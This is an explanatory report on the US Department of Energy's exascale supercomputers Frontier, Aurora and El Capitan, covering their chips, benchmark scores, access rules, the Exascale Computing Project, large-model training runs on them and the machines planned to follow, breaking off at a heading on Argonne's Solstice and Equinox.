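# The US exascale supercomputers Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan as machines for large AI models

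## The three machines, the Exascale Computing Project and the people in charge

Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan are the US Department of Energy's three exascale supercomputers. Frontier is at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, and El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California. "Exascale" means that each can carry out at least a billion billion arithmetic operations per second. The department bought them mainly to simulate physical systems such as stars, reactors, the climate and, at Livermore, nuclear weapons. But all three get most of their speed from graphics processors (GPUs), the kind of chip companies use to train large AI models, so the machines could in principle do that work too. How well they suit it depends first on what kind of arithmetic their chips do fastest.

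### One machine, several speeds

Supercomputer builders measure speed in flops, or floating-point operations per second. These operations are additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. An exaflop is 10^18 operations per second, a petaflop is a thousandth of that, and a teraflop is a millionth.

The number of operations a machine can do per second depends on how many bits each number takes up. Scientific simulation normally uses 64-bit numbers, called double precision (FP64), because a simulation may run for millions of steps and small rounding errors can accumulate. Neural networks can be trained with much less precise numbers, and most AI work uses low precision, meaning 16 bits or fewer. A 16-bit number needs a quarter of the memory and a quarter of the traffic between memory and processor, and a chip designer can fit many more 16-bit multipliers into the same area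 of silicon. *Aurora* (Allen, Anchell and colleagues, 2025) reports measuring about 29 teraflops in double precision on one of the machine's GPUs and about 420 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic, roughly fourteen times as much.

Two benchmarks measure the two speeds. HPL, which is used to rank supercomputers in the TOP500, solves a huge system of linear equations, Ax = b, entirely in double precision. It first factorises A into two triangular matrices, L and U. This step accounts for nearly all of the work, taking about (2/3)n³ operations for n unknowns. The score is the number of operations divided by the time taken.

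HPL-MxP solves the same kind of problem but does the factorisation in lower precision. On Aurora, Allen and colleagues used a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. The first answer x is therefore rough. The program then computes the error r = b − Ax in double precision, uses the low-precision L and U to find a correction, adds it to x, and repeats until the answer is as accurate as HPL's. The score is the number of operations the full double-precision method would need, divided by the time taken, so saving time raises the score.

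In the June 2026 scores from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), how the three American machines compare depends on the column. LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen that entered the list that month, is included for comparison.

| Machine | HPL, double precision (exaflops) | HPL-MxP, mixed precision (exaflops) | Ratio | Power during HPL (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 | 42.2 |
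| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 | 29.7 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 | 24.6 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 38.7 |

LineShine ranked first on HPL but fourth on HPL-MxP. Its HPL-MxP score is low relative to its HPL score, which TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) links to its use of ordinary processors (CPUs) without dedicated low-precision accelerators. Germany's JUPITER Booster, with less than half of LineShine's HPL score, scored almost as high on HPL-MxP. The order of Aurora and Frontier also reverses between the two benchmarks.

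The ratio also gives a rough idea of how far a chip's designers favoured AI. CHIE-4, which the Japanese company SoftBank built from Nvidia's B200 chips, reaches 0.135 exaflops on HPL, and its HPL-MxP score is 24.4 times as high. None of the three American machines has a ratio close to that. Their chips devote a good deal of silicon to double precision, which a buyer who wanted only to train language models would not pay for.

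The top ten were unchanged in the November 2026 TOP500 list, and only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the fewest on record (TOP500, 2026).

These rankings cover only systems whose owners submit a score, and companies with the largest AI clusters mostly do not. Microsoft's Eagle is the only American commercial machine in the top ten. El Capitan's second place therefore does not show where it would rank among AI computers. HPL-MxP also does not test training. It uses dense linear algebra, which keeps the chips unusually busy. On HPCG, a benchmark that depends much more on memory, El Capitan reaches 17.41 petaflops, about 1 per cent of its HPL speed.

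### What is inside them

Each of the three supercomputers is a collection of nodes connected by a fast network, and each node is a computer with its own processors and memory. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) supplied the underlying platform and the network, called Slingshot, for all three, but the machines use different chips.

| | Frontier | Aurora | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 9,856 | 10,624 | 11,520 |
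| Processors in each node | 1 AMD CPU, 4 AMD MI250X GPUs | 2 Intel Xeon Max CPUs, 6 Intel Max 1550 GPUs | 4 AMD MI300A chips, each CPU and GPU in one |
| GPUs in total | 39,424 | 63,744 | 46,080 |
| GPU halves in total | 78,848 | 127,488 | does not apply |
| Fast memory per GPU | 128 GB | 128 GB | 128 GB, shared with the CPU |

Node counts vary by source. The figure for Frontier comes from the *Frontier User Guide* of the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which runs the machine, while many research papers still give the older 9,408. For El Capitan, LLNL lists 11,520 nodes, but *El Capitan*, a page in Glenn Lockwood's technical notes on large supercomputers, gives 11,136 at the machine's debut. The current TOP500 entry lists 11.34 million cores. Each MI300A has 24 CPU cores and 228 GPU units, so that total corresponds to 11,250 nodes.

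GPU counts cause more confusion than node counts. An MI250X consists of two pieces of silicon, each with its own 64 GB of memory, and Frontier's software treats them as two GPUs. AMD calls each piece a GCD. Aurora's GPUs also come in two parts, which Intel calls tiles or stacks. Researchers who report a training run on Frontier often write "GPU" when they mean half of one. Tsaris, Wahib and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Cross-Channel Hierarchical Aggregation for Foundation Models*, for example, scaled a method for training image models to 1,024 GPUs on Frontier, and explain that they count halves. That makes 512 physical GPUs, or 128 nodes, a little over 1 per cent of the machine. A reader who equated this with 1,024 Nvidia GPUs would overstate the size of the run.

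In an MI300A, the CPU and GPU share one pool of memory, so neither has to copy data to the other. This suits simulations that move work back and forth between them.

Allen and colleagues write that Intel designed Aurora's GPU in the expectation that scientific computing and AI would converge. Each of its cores has a vector unit, which handles double precision (FP64), and a wider matrix unit for the low-precision multiplications that dominate neural networks. The designers doubled the vector unit's FP64 rate instead of adding FP64 to the matrix unit, because this would benefit more kinds of simulation, which is Aurora's main job.

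The planners' tests show what they understood by AI. They wanted a group of reference applications to run at least 50 times as fast as on an older 20-petaflop machine. Four of these were machine-learning programs, with models that are all tiny by the standards of 2026. Allen and colleagues report a 42-fold gain on ResNet-50, an image classifier, and a 70-fold gain on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The other two, a cancer-drug model and a program for particle physics, gained more than 120-fold. For the drug model, Aurora ran 48 separate copies on every node, each training with different settings. This is a useful way to fill a supercomputer, but it is a very different task from spreading one enormous model over thousands of nodes.

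### Who gets to use them

Frontier was the first of the three machines and, in 2022, the first on the TOP500 to pass an exaflop on HPL. It opened fully to outside users in April 2023. The Exascale Computing Project's *Foundations to National Progress* dates Aurora to 2024, though general users got access only in the first quarter of 2025. Both machines belong to the Department of Energy's Office of Science, which runs them as open research facilities. Any researcher in the world with a large enough problem may apply for time at Argonne (Argonne Leadership Computing Facility [ALCF], 2024), and Oak Ridge works the same way.

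Most of the computing time goes to the winners of two yearly competitions. INCITE, the larger, is open to any field of science, while ALCC gives more weight to the Energy Department's own priorities. Reviewers judge the science, and for INCITE the facilities' staff also check whether the applicant's software can use a big machine. For 2025 the threshold on Aurora was about 2,000 nodes, a fifth of the system. Argonne spent several years preparing 19 early projects for this test, and Allen and colleagues report that 16 passed. A winning project receives a budget of node-hours (one node for one hour) and waits in a queue. Using all of Frontier for one day takes about 237,000 node-hours. A scientist at Oak Ridge or Argonne has to fit a training run into an allowance and a shared timetable, while an AI company that owns its cluster can give it over to one run for months.

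A substantial minority of projects in Aurora's first year used AI. Allen and colleagues list the programming tools of every project, and 10 of the 34 INCITE projects and 3 of the 13 ALCC projects used AI frameworks, some alongside conventional simulation code. One of these AI projects was AuroraGPT, Argonne's effort to build language models for science. The list does not separate large models from small ones, so at most 13 projects in total trained large models.

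Unlike Frontier and Aurora, El Capitan belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear warheads, and serves its weapons laboratories. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so these laboratories use simulations, along with experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, to judge whether ageing warheads are still safe and would still work. Rob Neely, Livermore's associate director for weapon simulation and computing, told reporters in November 2024 that El Capitan would let the laboratory account for manufacturing imperfections and hostile environments, according to Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025). Designers usually have to model a weapon in three dimensions to include such details, which takes far more computation.

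Livermore unveiled the machine that same month and first ran it on an open network. It moved to a classified network at the end of March 2025, according to NNSA's *Quarterly Highlights* (2025), and within months weapons designers had used it for that year's formal assessment of the stockpile. They ran sets of three-dimensional simulations at medium resolution and several more at high resolution.

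Researchers without a clearance can use Tuolumne, a sister machine with the same chips. LLNL lists it at 1,152 nodes, about a tenth as many as El Capitan. Most AI researchers cannot use El Capitan itself, which has the highest HPL-MxP score of any American machine.

### The Exascale Computing Project

The exascale machines also required software work, because much of the Energy Department's scientific software dated from before GPUs, and code for Nvidia's chips would not run unchanged on AMD's or Intel's. The department therefore split its exascale effort into three parts, according to the Exascale Computing Project (ECP): preparing the sites, paying vendors for the engineering the new machines needed, and the ECP itself, which concentrated on software and applications. The ECP began in 2016 and was to spend $1.8 billion over seven years.

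The Exascale Computing Project's four stated aims were to make the machines able to run applications of national importance, produce software that would last for years afterwards, keep the American supercomputer industry healthy, and maintain the country's lead. Diachin (2023), in *DOE Exascale Computing Project*, counts 15 national laboratories, about 1,000 participants and 81 research projects. According to Heroux (2024), they produced 25 applications and 70 software products, and six American vendors took part. The applications covered subjects such as wind farms, earthquakes, fusion plasmas and the climate. The software products were the underlying mathematical libraries, compilers, tools for finding faults, and layers of code that let one program run on chips from several makers.

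Unusually for research, the department funded the ECP as a construction project, like a new laboratory building, and its managers used earned-value management. They gave each piece of work a budget and a deadline, then compared the value of the finished work with the value of the work planned by that point. *Scalable Delivery of Scalable Libraries and Tools (2023)*, an account of the ECP's software work, credits this method with showing early when any of its 35 teams was understaffed or heading the wrong way, so that managers could correct the work or end it.

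Three people led the project in turn. Paul Messina of Argonne, its first director, got it started and handed over in 2017 to Doug Kothe, who had been in charge of the ECP's applications. When Kothe left for Sandia National Laboratories in 2023, his deputy, Lori Diachin of Livermore, took over for the project's last months. Kothe was Sandia's chief research officer in October 2025, when he presented the project's history and lessons in *Exascale Computing Project* (2025).

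In late September 2023 Diachin reported that three months of technical work remained, and the team was already starting to close the project and write it up. The final report to the department's advisory committee, *DOE Exascale Computing Project* (Diachin, 2024), followed in May 2024. In it, Diachin said that the ECP was a success, on time and under budget, and that more than 1,000 researchers had learned to program GPUs.

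That is the project director's own judgment, but some harder evidence supports it. The ECP passed the formal performance tests the department set. On Aurora, Allen and colleagues report gains of 84 to 277 times over the starting point for three ECP applications. There were only three because Aurora became available to application teams late in 2023, just as the ECP was ending, and El Capitan appeared almost a year after that. Fourteen of Aurora's first-year projects then used ECP software or included people from ECP teams.

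The ECP left less for AI. Of the 15 ECP application teams that worked with Argonne on Aurora, only one, CANDLE, used AI frameworks. CANDLE applied deep learning to cancer research and produced the drug model with 48 copies per node. The ECP was planned before large language models became important, and its spending reflected the priorities of that time. Teams that later wanted to train such models on these machines could build on the ECP's experience with AMD and Intel chips, but they had to get most of their training software elsewhere.

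Software needs upkeep because new chips and operating systems often break parts of it. Congress mentioned the need to sustain the ECP's software in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Since the ECP ended, the Energy Department has paid for maintenance through a group of smaller projects, which work together in the Consortium for the Advancement of Scientific Software. Michael Heroux of Sandia, who had directed software technology at the ECP, leads one of them, PESO.

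### Who led what

A laboratory director is responsible for an institution with thousands of staff, and computing is only part of its work. An associate director usually heads all computing. Below that, a facility director runs the centre that operates the machine, and a project director buys and installs a particular system. Leading AI research is often a separate job.

At Oak Ridge, Stephen Streiffer became laboratory director in October 2023, when Frontier was already running. Justin Whitt directed the project that delivered Frontier. Georgia Tourassi, associate laboratory director for computing in 2024, previously led the division that houses the computing facility. Prasanna Balaprakash came from Argonne in 2023 to direct Oak Ridge's AI programmes and co-wrote the image-model paper with Tsaris and colleagues.

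Paul Kearns, who became Argonne's director in 2017, led the laboratory through Aurora's construction. Susan Coghlan directed the Aurora project, and Michael Papka directed the computing facility. Both worked under Rick Stevens, whose title OLCF gave in September 2024 as associate laboratory director for computing, environment and life sciences. Coghlan, Papka and Stevens all co-wrote the paper on Aurora's design. Stevens comes closest to linking the history of exascale computing with that of large AI models. He led CANDLE under the ECP and then AuroraGPT, so Argonne's head of computing was also its chief advocate of large models.

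Livermore's chain of command runs through the weapons programme. Kim Budil became laboratory director in March 2021. As of November 2024, Neely's post covered both weapons simulation and the computing that serves it. Bronis de Supinski, chief technology officer of the laboratory's computing centre, set its strategy for large machines. Terri Quinn, a senior manager at the centre, also directed the ECP's work on hardware and integration in the project's early years. In Washington, Thuc Hoang managed the El Capitan project for the NNSA. The agency credits Hoang and the headquarters team with the industry partnerships behind the machine's combined CPU and GPU chip. In 2025 they received a Service to America Medal, an award for federal civil servants.

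## Training and testing large AI models on the machines

A language model of quite ordinary size is too big to train on one GPU half of Frontier or Aurora. The model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of building it, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) over and over across a huge body of text. After every batch of text, the training program adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions, and for this it has to store several numbers per parameter. At Intel, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, count at least 16 bytes:

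- 2 bytes for the parameter itself, as a 16-bit number
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment
- 4 bytes for a more exact 32-bit copy of the parameter
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients, which smooth the adjustments

A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 112 GB, but a GPU half has only 64 GB. One of El Capitan's chips, with 128 GB, could just hold those numbers. But training also needs room for activations, the results that the program keeps from each layer until it has computed the gradients. A trillion-parameter model needs 16 terabytes, the memory of 250 GPU halves, not counting activations.

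### How engineers split a model

The simplest way to use many GPUs is data parallelism. Each GPU half holds a copy of the model and works on different text, and the halves average their gradients before the next step. This speeds up training but saves no memory. Engineers therefore often divide the running averages and the 32-bit copies among the GPU halves, so that each half updates only a slice of the parameters and then sends the result to the others. When these data are divided among thousands of halves, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up little more than 28 GB on each half, which fits in its memory.

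Larger models have to be split up. Tensor parallelism does this by cutting the matrices in each layer into strips and giving one strip to each GPU half. The halves must then combine their partial results in every layer, which takes very fast connections. On Frontier, data moves at up to 200 GB per second between GPU halves in the same node but at only 25 GB per second between nodes, according to *X-MoE* (Yuan, Dash and colleagues, 2025). Tensor parallelism on Frontier therefore works best within the eight GPU halves of one node.

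Pipeline parallelism splits a model's layers into stages that run on different GPUs. It needs less communication, but the later stages are idle until the first piece of work reaches them, and the early ones are idle at the end of each batch. With p stages and a batch cut into m pieces, the idle time is about (p − 1)/m of the working time. Using more pieces reduces the idle time but makes the batch larger.

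Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks ("experts") and use a few for each token. Each GPU half stores some of the experts, and the program sends each token to the halves that hold its experts. Most large runs combine several of these methods.

### Oak Ridge's trillion-parameter test

In *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023), Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues at Oak Ridge tried such combinations to find out how efficiently Frontier could train models of 22 billion, 175 billion and 1 trillion parameters. They first had to adapt Megatron-DeepSpeed, a standard training program written for Nvidia's chips, to run on AMD's. A conversion tool translated the Nvidia-specific code, and AMD's developers helped with missing libraries. The team then used a search program to test ways of splitting the 175-billion-parameter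 model, in jobs of up to 20 minutes. Many of these jobs ran out of memory, though fewer did as the search went on.

For the trillion-parameter model, the team chose 8-way tensor parallelism and 64 pipeline stages, so each copy of the model used 512 GPU halves. Each copy processed 1,600 text sequences per batch, which by the formula above keeps idle time to about 4 per cent of working time. The largest runs used six copies, or 3,072 halves.

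Utilisation, the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that a run achieves, was 38.4 per cent for the 22-billion-parameter model, 36.1 per cent for the 175-billion-parameter model and 32.0 per cent for the trillion-parameter model. That peak is 191.5 teraflops for each half of a GPU in 16-bit arithmetic. Feiyi Wang, one of the study's leaders, called the efficiency "decent but not decent enough" in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Going big*.

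The team did not try to finish training a model. Training ran for a few hours on about 100 million tokens, and the trillion-parameter model went through only ten steps. Oak Ridge National Laboratory put this amount of text at about a ten-thousandth of what was needed. The same amount is about 1/200,000 of the 20 trillion tokens in the study's example of training a trillion-parameter model.

Many headlines wrongly announced that Frontier had trained a trillion-parameter model. Lockwood corrected them at length in *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier*. The test used 384 of Frontier's roughly 9,400 nodes, or 4 per cent, not 8 per cent as some press reports said. The mistake probably came from dividing the 3,072 GPU halves used in the test by the machine's roughly 38,000 whole GPUs.

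Lockwood thought the methods would be familiar to anyone training large models in industry, but still considered the result important. Earlier demonstrations at this scale had all used Nvidia's chips, while Oak Ridge got good efficiency from AMD's chips and HPE's network, mostly with existing software.

Later work on Frontier suggests that was a little optimistic, at least for newer kinds of model. When Yuan and colleagues ran two leading programs for training mixture-of-experts models on Frontier's chips, neither reached 10 teraflops per GPU, less than a tenth of the peak. The programs depended on code written for Nvidia's chips and sent up to three-quarters of their tokens between GPUs redundantly. The team's own software could train a 545-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs, ten times the size existing methods could train on the same hardware.

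Another group had similar success with ordinary models of 10 and 20 billion parameters. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) reports that a published method for reducing traffic between GPUs gave a gain of up to 40.5 per cent, and that adapting it to Frontier's layout gave up to 70.7 per cent more. So Frontier can train large models reasonably fast, but each new model design may need months of specialist work that owners of Nvidia clusters can largely avoid.

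### Language models on Aurora

Intel's engineers went further than Oak Ridge in that they finished training two models. In April 2026, Vooturi and colleagues described Mula-1B, which uses all of its 1.3 billion parameters for every token, and Mula-7B-A1B, a mixture-of-experts model with 6.9 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are active for each token. They trained each model on 4 trillion tokens, using 256 nodes, or 2.4 per cent of Aurora.

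The two models needed about the same amount of computation, but the mixture of experts, Mula-7B-A1B, was clearly better. It scored 47.3 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while Mula-1B scored 25.9 per cent, no better than guessing. OLMoE, a model of the same design from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 50.5 per cent after somewhat longer training on the same text. The close match with OLMoE shows that Intel's chips and software train a model correctly over trillions of tokens, though neither Mula model can compete with the commercial models of 2026.

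The engineers also trained models of 20, 100 and 220 billion parameters, but stopped each after 100 billion tokens, a fortieth of the text. They ran the largest on 384 to 12,288 GPU halves, the latter almost a tenth of Aurora, to see how speed changed with the size of the run. Scaling efficiency stayed at around 90 per cent, meaning that each half did about 90 per cent as much work as in the smallest run. Vooturi and colleagues do not report utilisation, and a program can scale well while using its chips poorly.

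When a run uses thousands of GPUs, a node is always likely to fail. In a hard failure, a node drops out and the run stops. The engineers' software then automatically restarts the run, replacing the failed node with one of a few spares reserved in advance. A soft failure is more dangerous because the node keeps running but produces invalid numbers, which can spread through the whole model and into its saved copies. The software checks each half of every GPU for invalid values and, if it finds any, stops the run and replaces the node.

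The program always keeps two full saved copies, in case a failure occurs while it is writing one. It also saves the parameters alone at regular intervals, so that engineers can go back to a point before training went wrong. These saves take an eighth of the space of a full copy.

Argonne National Laboratory has delivered much smaller models than it planned for its AuroraGPT project. The laboratory's *AuroraGPT* describes a planned series of models for science, from 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more, and TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* said that a trillion-parameter model was already in training. Foreman (2025), one of the project's two training leaders, presented two models in a December talk, also titled *AuroraGPT*: a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens with 64 nodes, and a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 7 trillion tokens in runs of 256 and 520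 nodes.

The project also produced data pipelines, training software and several versions of the 7-billion-parameter model adapted for chat. One improvement cut the time to index 2 trillion tokens from about an hour to two minutes. The difficulties Foreman listed included new hardware, training software with little support for Intel's chips, and a shared file system that other users' jobs could disrupt. An AI company with its own cluster can avoid most of these difficulties.

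### Large models for science

The AI model that has come closest to using all of Aurora is AERIS, a weather model. It comes in versions from 1.3 billion to 80 billion parameters and was trained on a global record of past weather, on a grid with points about 30 kilometres apart. AERIS is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a forecast remains. Repeating this with different noise gives a range of possible forecasts.

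Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues (2025) trained their AERIS model on 10,080 nodes, about 95 per cent of Aurora, and sustained 10.21 exaflops in mixed precision, with 16-bit numbers for the most demanding calculations. This is about 84 teraflops per half-GPU, roughly two-fifths of the 16-bit speed that Allen and colleagues measured on the chip.

AERIS could spread this widely partly because it divides the weather map into windows and relates points only to others in the same window. The windows shift in the next layer so that information can travel between them. Each node can process its own windows and needs to exchange relatively little data with the others. Hatanpää and colleagues report that the model beat IFS ENS, the leading European ensemble forecast, at medium range and stayed stable in forecasts of up to 90 days. An exascale machine can therefore train a competitive scientific model, but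 a team training a language model could not simply copy the window method.

El Capitan's best-known AI work produced training data rather than a trained model. Before the machine moved to classified work, a Livermore team used it and its smaller sister system, Tuolumne, to predict the structures of more than 41 million proteins, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Protein-Folding Workflow* (2025). The predictions are used to train OpenFold3, an open alternative to Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, because laboratory experiments have revealed too few structures to train such a model. The team's software, ElMerFold, ran 17 times as fast as the original program. The laboratory also reports that the heavy load exposed hardware bottlenecks before El Capitan began its main job.

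### How far from a frontier model?

The number of operations needed to train a language model is roughly 6 × active parameters × tokens. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter to make the prediction and four to work out the gradients. The table uses this formula to estimate how long each of the runs above would take on all of Frontier. The estimates are for 75,264 GPU halves (the number in the 9,408 nodes that older papers give), each running at the 32 per cent utilisation of Oak Ridge's trillion-parameter test.

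| Run | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Time on all of Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge's trillion-parameter test | 1 trillion | 100 million | 6 × 10^20 | 2 minutes |
| Mula-220B-A10B | 10 billion | 100 billion | 6 × 10^21 | 22 minutes |
| Mula-7B-A1B | 1.3 billion | 4 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | 2 hours |
| AuroraGPT-2B | 2 billion | 7 trillion | 8 × 10^22 | 5 hours |
| AuroraGPT-7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10^22 | 5 hours |
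| A run of 10^26 operations | – | – | 10^26 | 251 days |

The last row is for comparison with commercial models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). That figure includes the training that follows pre-training, according to a clarification on social media reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The most capable models may have used more, since the figure doesn't cover every model.

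The finished language models trained on Aurora used less than a thousandth of 10^26 operations. They fell short of that figure more because of limited time and nodes than because of the machines' size. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 17 years on 3,072 GPU halves, the number used in the Oak Ridge test. It would take a little over eight months on all of Frontier, if the laboratory stopped nearly everything else.

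That estimate is probably too low, because it assumes the whole machine would run as efficiently as 4 per cent of it did. Frontier could hold 147 copies of Oak Ridge's trillion-parameter model, and at 1,600 sequences per copy, every batch would contain about 480 million tokens. Dash and colleagues knew of no open model trained with batches above 16 million tokens, and warned that training can go wrong when batches get too large. With batches of 16 million tokens, each copy would have about 54 sequences to pass through 64 pipeline stages, and the GPUs would be idle more than half the time.

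Engineers could reduce this loss by splitting the model differently or by choosing a model with fewer active parameters, which needs fewer GPUs per copy. But nobody has published a language-model run that shows how well this would work across a whole exascale machine for months. The same number of operations also would not produce a model as good as Claude, because AI companies keep much of their data and many of their methods private.

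### Testing and using other people's models

The laboratories also work with models that companies have already trained. They score these models on scientific tasks, host them for staff and test them for national-security risks, though little of this work needs an exascale machine.

The AuroraGPT team planned to evaluate its own models on Aurora and on Polaris, an older Argonne machine with Nvidia chips. *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025) describes a method that combines multiple-choice questions, open-ended problems and observation of scientists at work. For one astronomy test, a Google model wrote 4,425 questions from 885 review articles, and people checked 200 of the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, but by September 2025 the test was probably too easy to separate the leading models. In another test, SciCode, models must write working programs for 80 research problems, divided into 338 smaller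 steps.

The largest exercise took place on 28 February 2025, when about 1,500 scientists at nine laboratories tried models from OpenAI and Anthropic on problems from their own fields and assessed more than 15,000 answers. Such an exercise shows what researchers want from a model better than a multiple-choice test does, but its results are a poor basis for ranking models because the volunteers chose their own problems. Thakur does not name a laboratory machine for the event, and both companies normally offered these models only through commercial services.

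Argonne hosts about 30 models for everyday use, including versions of AuroraGPT, on Sophia, a smaller cluster of Nvidia A100 chips. By September 2025 this service had handled more than 8.7 million requests. Its software can also run on Polaris and Aurora, but the regular service ran on Sophia. Keeping popular models loaded on a few dedicated nodes lets scientists get answers at once, without waiting in a supercomputer's queue.

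Livermore's computing centre also runs models with downloadable weights for its users, including on its classified network. It gives each user $500 a year to spend on commercial models for sensitive but unclassified work. *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable* (Westlund, 2026) describes both services but does not say that El Capitan runs either.

In July 2025 Anthropic extended its business version of Claude to the whole Livermore laboratory, about 10,000 people. FedScoop's *Anthropic makes generative AI widely available at major national lab* describes a commercial service, so staff could use Claude without El Capitan running it. The article also reports that Anthropic planned to add a more secure version for unclassified government data.

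A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon threatened that arrangement in February 2026. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered most federal agencies to stop using the company's products immediately, PBS reported. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) listed Livermore among the users affected. The Energy Department did not answer when FedScoop asked about its plans for phasing Claude out.

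The order also threatened national-security testing. According to Salem (2026) in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, the NNSA had begun working with Anthropic in August 2025 on a tool for screening nuclear knowledge. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, the third weapons laboratory alongside Livermore and Sandia, had worked with OpenAI on safety and on assessing how well its models reason. No machine has been publicly named for either project, and such testing may not need a supercomputer, since experts can question a model through an ordinary connection to the company's servers.

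OpenAI's models went onto Venado, a government supercomputer at Los Alamos, rather than one of the three exascale machines. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia chips that each combine a CPU and a GPU. In August 2025, after moving to a classified network, it began running OpenAI's o-series reasoning models for researchers at all three weapons laboratories, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025). The researchers were to use the models in work such as studying how plutonium ages. The models are there to support secret research more than to be tested, and OpenAI's software was probably easier to run on Venado's Nvidia chips than it would have been on El Capitan.

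## The machines planned to follow them

In the last week of October 2025, the Department of Energy announced nine more supercomputers: five at Argonne, two at Oak Ridge and two at Los Alamos, as Zhang reported in *DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs* (2025). Only Discovery has a published role as the replacement for an exascale machine.

A replacement machine at these laboratories takes over work that is mostly simulation, so it needs fast double precision as well as fast AI arithmetic, and it should run the software written for the old machine. An AI machine added beside an existing one doesn't need fast double precision or compatibility with the old software, because the existing machine keeps running the simulations. Its builder can use chips that are already on sale.

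| Machine | Role | Main chips | Builders | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, Oak Ridge | Replaces Frontier | AMD MI430X GPUs, number not announced | HPE, AMD | Delivery due in 2028, use in 2029 |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | AI machine beside Frontier | Over 4,000 AMD MI355X GPUs | AMD, HPE | Open since November 2026 |
| Equinox, Argonne | AI machine beside Aurora | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | Nvidia, Oracle | Due in 2026, no sign of completion |
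| Solstice, Argonne | AI machine beside Aurora | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | Nvidia, Oracle | No delivery date |
| Mission, Los Alamos | Replaces Crossroads, an older weapons machine | Nvidia Vera Rubin, number not announced | HPE, Nvidia | Due in 2027 or 2028 |
| Vision, Los Alamos | Research machine that builds on Venado | Nvidia Vera Rubin, number not announced | HPE, Nvidia | Due in 2027 or 2028 |

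The other three Argonne machines are Minerva and Tara, for AI prediction, and Janus, for training people in AI and supercomputing.

### Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge

Lux is the only machine in the table that researchers can use today. OLCF gives Lux's peak speed as 20 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, the precision it lists for AI training, and 317 petaflops in double precision. Lux reached 221 petaflops on HPL, about a sixth of Frontier's score, which put it 14th on the November 2026 TOP500 list.

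For AI, Lux and Frontier are much closer. Frontier's theoretical peak in 16-bit arithmetic is about 15 exaflops, so Lux is somewhat faster with a tenth as many GPUs, if a team can train its model in 8 bits. At the 32 per cent utilisation that Oak Ridge reached in its trillion-parameter test, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about six months on all of Lux and a little over eight on Frontier.

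Oak Ridge's director, Stephen Streiffer, said Lux would have about three times the AI capacity of current supercomputers, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025). Compared with Frontier, that is roughly true only of Lux's 4-bit speed of 40 exaflops, which OLCF lists for running finished models, not training them.

Lux shares Frontier's file system, so a researcher can generate data by simulation on Frontier and then train a model on the same files with Lux. This is a good reason to put an AI machine next to a simulation machine instead of in a separate data centre.

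The first plan was to have Lux running within six months of the announcement, by spring 2026. It was still under construction in July, according to StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer*, and was live by 20 November, as Amir reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). Oracle also seems to have dropped out of the project. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025) describes Lux as using Oracle's cloud software, but Lockwood noticed that references to Oracle quietly disappeared around early 2026.

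Discovery is a much bigger project. HPE will build it on its next supercomputer platform, the Cray GX5000, with MI430X GPUs and new-generation Venice CPUs, both from AMD. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told Reuters that the MI430X is a special variant of the company's AI chips that keeps important features of traditional supercomputing chips. Oak Ridge is therefore still pursuing simulation alongside AI. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Discovery will also be compatible with Frontier's software, which should spare scientists much of the rewriting that the Exascale Computing Project had to pay for.

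The department promises performance "far exceeding" Frontier's. Streiffer expected enormous gains too, but could not predict how large they would be.

### Solstice and Equinox at Argonne

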